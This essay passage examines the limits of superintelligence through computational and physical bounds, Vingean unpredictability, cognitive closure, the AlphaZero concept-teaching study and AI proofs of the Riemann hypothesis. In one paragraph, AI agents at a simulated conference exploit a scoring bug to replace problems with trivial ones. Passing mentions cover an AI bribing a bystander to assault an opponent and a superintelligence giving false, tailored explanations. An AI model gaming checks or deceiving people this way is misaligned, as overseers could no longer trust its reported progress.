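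AI has recently produced evidence on both sides of this question. In 1999 two computer scientists proposed the exponential time hypothesis, the claim that solving switch puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the first result lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the second raised it to 96%.

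The refutation makes no practical difference so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method is still an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number almost 40,000 digits long. No computer could store a puzzle that large. But experts relied for nearly 30 years on a limit that turned out not to exist, which is a good reason to distinguish limits people believe in from limits they have proved.

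Some problems are provably hard. For example, perfect play in a version of chess on ever larger boards takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. But we can infer little from this about what a superintelligence could do. Genewein and colleagues expect that no machine will ever play provably perfect chess on an ordinary board, because there are too many possible games to search, but a machine doesn't have to play perfectly to beat everybody. Similarly, a delivery company rarely needs the shortest possible route, and would be happy with one that is 1% longer. Often we can't learn whether there is a fast way to get a good enough answer until someone finds one.

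### Light and heat

If current physics is right, no intelligence could send a signal faster than light. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to travel halfway around the world and back, which would feel like a day and a half to a mind that runs a million times faster than a person. A message to Mars takes at least three minutes, which would feel like almost six years. A very fast mind spread over a large distance would therefore work more like an organization whose offices communicate by letter than like one person.

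Computation also uses energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle. At that limit, the 20 watts that run a human brain would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Today's AI chips use very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if an operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chips could become more than a hundred thousand times as efficient before reaching the limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy.

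The absolute limit on speed is even further away. According to Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Common estimates for the brain are around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Bits and operations are not quite comparable, but no plausible conversion would close the gap.

### Facts that someone has to measure

Thinking cannot replace evidence when two theories fit everything known so far. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. It takes about 10,000 tosses for the expected difference in heads to reach twice the usual random error. A superintelligence would need about as many tosses as a statistics student. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent that learns as efficiently as possible on average, would need to see the results of the tosses.

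Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed to answer a question, but only down to a limit. If one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Testing a mixture of drops from half the samples shows which half contains the virus, and repeating this with the remaining samples finds the right one in at most ten tests. No plan, however clever, is guaranteed to find it in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

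The time each test takes is another limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things, economies and the weather take as long as the processes they study, unless someone can simulate those processes accurately enough. Using an AI to design a drug faster would not shorten a two-year trial of that drug. Manufacturing takes time too, which limits how quickly an AI could improve the chips it runs on.

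Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suspects a deeper problem called the "abstraction barrier". AI learns mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and cause. A model trained only on texts from before Newton seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. If so, machines might recombine human ideas brilliantly without forming fundamentally new ones. But people also needed new observations and new mathematics to get from Newton to Einstein, so the example is better evidence that any mind needs contact with the world than that machines can't form concepts.

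### What intelligence needs besides itself

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei lists five factors that limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and physical law. His example of the need for data is particle physics, where physicists have many theories but too little evidence from accelerators to choose between them. The constraints from people include laws, habits, and companies' slow adoption of new technology.

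Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around most of these obstacles, though never around physical law. For example, researchers can build faster instruments or replace some animal experiments with cells in a dish. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His forecast depends on how much of the waiting in biology is unavoidable.

While Amodei's factors limit what a finished system could achieve, Genewein and colleagues also list obstacles that might stop anyone from building a superintelligence in the first place. They pair each with something that might overcome it:

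| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | simulations, and data that AI generates |
| Chips, energy and materials cost too much | income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Neural networks turn out not to be enough | new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research keeps getting harder | larger numbers of better AI researchers |
| Human concepts limit what AI can learn | learning directly from the world, or large groups of AIs |
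| Nobody can score superhuman work | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
| Governments or the public slow development down | competition between companies and countries |

None of these is a proven limit, and Genewein and colleagues consider the importance of each an open question. They are fairly optimistic that AI could cope with research getting harder. Economists have estimated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company that already had one good AI researcher could run 20 copies within hours or weeks. The copies would still have to share laboratories and wait for experiments.

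The problem of scoring superhuman work may be harder to solve, because a system that improves by chasing a score will also find the faults in the scoring. In one experiment, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. An automatic training process would have rewarded the cheats for their apparent progress.

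### Are people anywhere near the limits?

Even if no intelligence can exceed a certain level at a task, people may still be far below that level. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed. The commenter says it could not predict the weather a year ahead but would be enormously more capable than humanity. Heninger and Johnson agree that there is ample room above human ability in many tasks, but they claim that there isn't in some others.

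An agent can sometimes get what it wants without predicting a chaotic process. Professional pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board by catching it with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Engineers design bridges to survive any likely storm instead of forecasting each one. Another commenter argues that people would likewise ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

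An agent can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a camera could locate the pinball to within a hundredth of a millimeter, and a small jet of air could nudge it after each bounce. By the next bounce the error would grow to about a twentieth of a millimeter, and another nudge would remove it. The ball could then stay between the disks indefinitely, even though the camera is 100,000 times less precise than the measurement that failed after 12 bounces.

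Controlling a chaotic system is sometimes easier than predicting it, but only while the agent can keep watching and nudging the system. If the agent loses contact, chaos soon erases its influence. It would also have more trouble against an opponent who pushed back, especially one who chose moves at random.

Human failure can be a misleading guide to what no intelligence could do. The best mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and someone might reasonably have concluded that no mind could prove it. AI proved it soon after becoming good at research mathematics. When a problem defeats every human expert, their failure alone doesn't show whether it is close to impossible or just a little too hard for people.

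On other problems, people were already near the limit. Aaronson describes a new method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, whose main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of links, and no method can do fundamentally better, because every method has to read all the links. But the best earlier method was slower by a factor of at most about four for any network a computer could store, so there was almost no speed to gain from solving this famous open problem.

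### Do the gains from intelligence diminish?

Heninger and Johnson describe two ways extra ability can become useless. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so unpredictable that nobody can do it well, like forecasting the weather a month ahead. They note that weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this took exponentially more computing. Political forecasting may be similar, since experts' accuracy in Philip Tetlock's studies fell toward chance about five years ahead. But those studies tested only people, so they can't show how much better a superintelligence would do.

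Chess has some of both patterns. Greater skill made an enormous difference for decades, until programs could beat any person. Now games between the best programs almost always end in draws from the normal starting position, so computer championships start from lopsided positions to get decisive results. In ordinary chess, a much better program would probably win few extra games, since a strong opponent can usually hold a draw. AI has not slowed down in this way in mathematics, where it has recently been solving famous problems faster than before.

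People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may also mean that each gain in ability takes more computing than the last. Genewein and colleagues report that giving today's models extra time to think improves their performance only up to a point. But this concerns how much computing an improvement takes, and a small improvement that takes a lot may still be very valuable.

Even where greater intelligence can improve performance only slightly, a small advantage can add up if the agent can use it repeatedly. Someone who predicts a currency's direction correctly 51% of the time has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 equal, independent bets. At 53%, the chance is about 97%.

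A capable agent also chooses what to work on, so its average advantage across all tasks understates what it could achieve. Professional pinball players earn most of their points on the predictable parts of the board. A superintelligence could likewise skip forecasting next month's weather and work on mathematics, software or materials, where skill may matter much more. Some of that work would also protect people from storms that nobody can forecast, for example by producing stronger building materials.

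## Can people predict or understand a mind greater than their own?

In 1966 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. A computer has raised the animal's intelligence to human level but, according to Olson's review *Singularity*, all it wants to do is read. Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first amplified human. He once tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

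Vinge once extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and felt as if he had fallen into an abyss. He concluded that history would reach the same point once people created intelligences greater than their own, where extrapolation would break down and the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about advanced AI, reprints his account in *Vingean uncertainty*.

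Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described science-fiction writers who felt an "opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable within decades. He called this point the Singularity, when people would have to discard their old models, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He could offer only analogies for what would follow, such as the rise of humankind.

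Vinge's conclusion goes much further than Campbell's letter. An author who can't write down a genius's thoughts might still be able to say what the genius will achieve.

### Why nobody can predict every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate why you can't predict every move of a player better than you. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself.

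A commenter on the page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and predict every move correctly. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes for each move, so a person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move. The objection also doesn't refute the argument, because someone who did this would be playing as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly. What people can predict depends on their time and tools.

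The argument rules out perfect prediction but not very good prediction. Many chess moves are obvious, such as taking back a piece, so a strong player might guess 95% of a computer's moves. Over a game of 40 moves, the player would still guess wrong about twice and would have only a 13% chance of getting every move right. The two wrong guesses might be the moves that win the game. Outside chess, much of what an intelligent agent does has nothing to do with its intelligence, so less intelligent people can predict it. For example, they can predict that a great physicist will take the 8:05 train if she always does.

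An agent can also be unpredictable without being more intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program may surprise people by searching options they rarely consider, even if it is less competent than they are overall. According to the article, most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior could have this explanation, so surprise alone is poor evidence of a greater mind.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

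Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it often would. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable, people become less sure what it will do next but more sure of the result.

This may seem odd, since the result depends on the moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would much rather play against RandomBlue.

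To see why, suppose there are only two moves to consider. The obvious one gives the computer a 60% chance of winning. The odd one is usually a mistake that lowers its chance to 20%, but one time in ten it contains a deep idea that raises its chance to 80%. You can't tell which kind of position this is, but Deep Blue can, so you should expect it to make the odd move 10% of the time. RandomBlue makes the odd move equally often, but without knowing whether it works. If both play equally well afterwards, their chances of winning are:

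| | Before the move | After the obvious move | After the odd move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 62% | 60% | 80% |
| RandomBlue | 57% | 60% | 26% |

The odd move is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because Deep Blue would do so only if it worked, but good news if RandomBlue makes it, because it is probably a mistake. The difference before the move is only five percentage points, but it recurs every turn, so over a whole game you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

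Vinge's essay contains a forecast of the same type. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that the readers would find a way out over several years of their own time, and he can predict this without saying how they would do it. So although he described an opaque wall, he was willing to predict a result on the other side of it.

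### When the result is uncertain too

In very simple domains where the best way to play is known, such as tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence can't find a better move. You could predict that a perfect player would draw against a good opponent, but not which square it would choose first, because all nine allow a draw. Arbital adds that the draw is certain only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could get onto the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

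Predicting the result also depends on knowing the agent's goal. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A spectator who thought a superhuman player of this variant was playing ordinary chess would confidently predict the wrong result. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers train a language model on examples and rewards, and can only test afterwards what goals it has learned.

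Arbital argues that people could still infer something about an agent whose goals they did not know. If they found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that a very capable designer had built the machine. The cables would be hardly any evidence of what the builder intended to do with the power, because electricity is useful for almost any purpose. But if the machine's past actions all had the same kind of effect, people might guess that this effect was its goal.

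Vingean confidence also disappears when two superhuman agents have opposing goals. If you watch two chess programs far better than you, you know that each is playing to win, but you can't predict which one will.

### Solutions people would not recognize

Chess players know the rules, so those who fail to predict a winning move can often work out afterwards why it won. Arbital describes a stronger possibility, in which people see a plan in advance and still don't realize that it will work. In its example, someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a vapor until it turns into liquid and gives off heat outdoors, then lets the liquid evaporate indoors, where it absorbs heat. People at the time kept water cool in porous jars, so they knew that evaporation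 cools things, but they had no reason to think that squeezing a vapor could reverse the process.

The 11th-century reader lacks knowledge, so the example would work even if the reader were a genius. A teenager today can learn how an air conditioner works in an afternoon. The example also assumes that nobody explains the drawing or switches on the machine, whose cold air anyone would recognize. It gives good reason to expect that people will sometimes misjudge a superintelligence's plans on paper, but it doesn't show that people could never understand those plans.

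Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* predicts surprises of this kind in "rich" domains, where people can keep finding better solutions by thinking further. People are also less likely to know all the rules of a rich domain, such as human psychology. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people have explored all of it. Guessing the combination of a well-made safe isn't rich either, because an almost correct guess gets the same response as any other wrong guess, so cleverness doesn't help.

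In a rich domain, people can't easily say how much a superintelligence could achieve. Arbital compares them to someone in the 10th century trying to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming limits that nobody has proved.

### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people may never be able to understand some things, however long or hard they try. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce the ones needed to grasp it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, so McGinn saw no reason to think that people could grasp everything. He thought the link between the brain and consciousness was probably beyond human understanding. People know about consciousness by introspection and about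 brains by observation, and he argued that neither could reveal what connects them.

Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer. The difference is important but not decisive, since a four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue without being able to follow the answer. The child will be able to follow it in ten years, though, so McGinn would have to show that adults have no similar room to grow.

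Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to machines. He claims that nobody can explain certain AI decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. One of his examples is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

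Yampolskiy uses a result about compression to argue that some explanations can't be shortened. There are 1,024 possible messages of ten bits but only 1,023 shorter ones (counting the empty message), so no method can shorten every ten-bit message without giving two of them the same shortened form. This proves that some messages are incompressible, but it doesn't show that explanations of the decisions people care about are among them. Hardly any explanation is completely accurate, either. If an applicant would have got the mortgage with a higher income, "your income was too low" is a good explanation, even if it leaves out 98 minor factors. Yampolskiy accepts that people also can't fully explain their own decisions, such as how they recognize a face.

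He also predicts that people couldn't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other, and 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach. No test could measure an IQ that high, so it can't mark the point where human understanding stops.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He bases this on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. People can add to their memory and speed with paper and machines. A mind with better hardware might therefore find an explanation sooner, but people could eventually understand any explanation it found.

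The weak point of this argument is the step from running a program to understanding it. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's calculations for 1,100 years would get the right move and might still not know why it was good. Deutsch could answer that this person could then look for the reason. McGinn doubts whether the search would ever succeed, since more time and paper help only if a human mind can form the right concept.

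History supports Deutsch less than it seems to. People have learned to think about curved space and quantum physics, although their ancestors never needed to. But both men would expect a record of successes, because people would never have noticed any concepts they could not form.

### Ants, apes and the length of a life

People often make McGinn's point by saying that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above apes or ants. Ants that live beside a highway don't know what it is, and no ant could learn. Vinge doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He calls a mind that is like a person's but faster "weakly superhuman", and one that differs in more than speed "strongly superhuman".

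These comparisons show that one mind can be unable to grasp what another understands, but they don't show that people would be unable to grasp what some greater mind understands. They also assume that minds can be ranked, which is disputed. Deutsch thinks there is a single threshold, which people have crossed and apes have not. Computers have a threshold of this kind. A simple pocket calculator can't play chess, but even a very old general-purpose computer with enough memory could eventually run a modern chess program. Mathematicians have proved this about computing, but nobody has proved that explanation works the same way.

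The comparisons also leave out teaching. People can ask for a simpler explanation, take notes, or divide a subject among a thousand colleagues, and an ant can do none of these things.

Even if Deutsch is right, people don't have unlimited time. If a mind reasons a thousand times as fast as a person, a person would need almost three years to follow one day of its reasoning. An explanation that takes 30 years to learn is useless to an official who has to approve or reject a plan this week. Yampolskiy accepts that people with infinite time might be able to follow some explanations that they can't follow in practice.

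In one of his examples, a chess computer could fully explain why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies after every move but the last, there would be 177,147 lines of play to check. Each would be easy to follow, but checking them all at a minute each would take four months without sleep. Chess players avoid checking every line by thinking in terms of ideas, such as an exposed king, that cover thousands of lines at once. Whether people can understand a superhuman player in practice may therefore depend on whether they can learn its ideas.

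### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for ideas in its neural network that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

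When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares the line of play it prefers with lines it judges to be worse. Each position in a line produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched for the simplest direction in that space of numbers along which every step of the preferred line scored at least as high as the matching step of the worse lines. They counted such a direction as a candidate concept. (If the plan's purpose was to avoid something, they looked for lower scores.)

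They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version did better on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

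Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
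| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. In another, it provokes a small weakness near the enemy king that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmasters called some of these ideas "something new" and "not natural".

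Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, because there were only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. One grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers used such a control only for the AI student, which learned much less from random positions.

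The grandmasters gained a skill that nobody could fully put into words. Schut and colleagues described the concepts but warn that their descriptions may not capture the concepts' full depth. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach.

There is some evidence that much of what makes a strong chess network strong is unlike human thinking. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. People may still be able to learn unfamiliar ideas from such networks. Schut and colleagues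 also took their concepts from AlphaZero's late layers, and the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them.

### How mathematicians have coped with AI proofs

The proofs of 2026 are a harder test because they come from research at the limits of human knowledge. On October 6, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. Within two weeks, specialists understood much of the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

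This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand AI's work, but it hardly tests McGinn's idea, since the solution required no new concepts. It does show that people can have every idea they need and still miss the solution for decades.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was much harder to read. Levent Alpöge released it on November 20 as 175,187 files of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and published no readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports his estimate that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, which would take 16 years to read at ten pages a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

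Nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is correct. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked all the files with Lean and the main results with a second, independently written program. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that neither check found an error and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. People can therefore recognize a solution they don't understand, at least in a field where a machine can check the answer.

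People have come to understand the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide on the website of the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into 14 components and summarizes it in three short paragraphs. The hard part sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false, the sums would have to exceed that limit somewhere. Mathematicians understand this second step well, so most of what remains mysterious is how the proof establishes the limit.

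On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, having eliminated more than 99% of the original's 17 million. But the short version is still computer code. Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and reduces the hard part to 13 statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a crucial bound unproved. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

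Two weeks is too short a time to tell whether people will understand it. Even a human's proof can take years to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of another famous problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, and experts needed until 2006 to publish full accounts. Mathematicians already accept results that hardly anyone has mastered completely. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, covers thousands of pages in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors.

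De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. If they are right about what "proof" means, Alpöge's files are not yet a proof, although they still establish beyond reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true. The quasi-Riemann result may have met the standard in October as experts worked it out, which suggests that meeting it is often a matter of time and effort. The mathematician Terence Tao would like his colleagues to put more effort into what he calls "proof digestion", and McBurnett quotes his hope that a result will get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

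AI is doing much of the work of making the proof understandable, since it helped to shorten it and to write Rubinstein's guide. People can still gain real understanding this way, as students do from a teacher, but they depend on the explainer's honesty. Yampolskiy warns that a superintelligence could give believable false explanations suited to each listener. A computer can check the steps of a mathematical proof, but people would have no comparable way to check a plan to reform an economy.

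### What a mind does, how, and what it is like

People who say they can't imagine a superintelligence may mean that they can't imagine what it would do, how it would do it, or what it would be like to be one. Failing at one of these doesn't mean failing at the others. For example, Deep Blue's opponents could expect to lose without knowing how, and its programmers knew in detail how it chose its moves but couldn't predict the next one.

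The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote about the last of the three problems in his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Bats navigate by the echoes of their own cries. A scientist could learn everything about how this works, and predict very well where a bat will fly, without knowing what the echoes are like for the bat. Imagining oneself with webbed arms and poor eyesight doesn't help, because that shows only what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat.

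People cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, even though bats are much less intelligent than people, so superior intelligence is not the cause of the difficulty. A superintelligence's experiences, if it had any, might also be impossible to imagine, but that would not make its behavior unpredictable, just as it doesn't make a bat's behavior unpredictable. With other people, we can often imagine an experience without understanding how it arises. Most of us know roughly what it is like for a friend to be hungry, but have no idea how the friend's brain produces the feeling.

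Vinge doubts that an amplified human, like the one in the story he never wrote, would do much to solve the problem, even though the same person would have been both kinds of mind. He argues that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, or it would come to resemble a repeating loop of tape. The later being would be everything the original person was and vastly more, and he asks what fellow feeling it could have with its earlier self. It might remember being an ordinary person, but it would have as much trouble describing its new experiences to ordinary people as a sighted person has describing color to someone born blind.

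### What fiction can show

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made one of the most serious attempts to write the kind of character Campbell thought impossible. In "Golem XIV", published in full in 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. Golem XIV loses interest in military strategy and instead lectures scientists about the failings of evolution and the limits of the human mind. It tells them it has to simplify itself to speak to them at all. An even more powerful machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people. In the end Golem also falls silent, and people argue about why.

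Lem thought of every idea in Golem's lectures, so the lectures can't be a sample of thought beyond human ability, however strange they sound. By the argument about Deep Blue, an author who could write down a superintelligence's best ideas would be able to think of them. Lem deals with this by leaving out the most advanced thoughts, which Golem mentions without explaining them and Honest Annie keeps to herself.

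Authors can write characters cleverer than themselves in limited ways. They can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, which is enough to portray a mind that differs from theirs only in speed. They can decide who committed a murder before they write the detective's reasoning. They can also make a plan succeed because the plot requires it. Readers who form their expectations of AI from novels may overlook that such a success is no evidence the plan would work in reality.

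Fiction is more informative about how people might behave. Lem could use what he knew about generals, committees and scientists to imagine how they would treat a machine that refused its orders. Daniel Keyes had already written a story about an amplified human, "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), in which an operation turns Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, into a genius for a few months. In his diary, Charlie's spelling improves and he learns that his friends had been laughing at him. Keyes describes Charlie's great scientific discovery in only a few lines.
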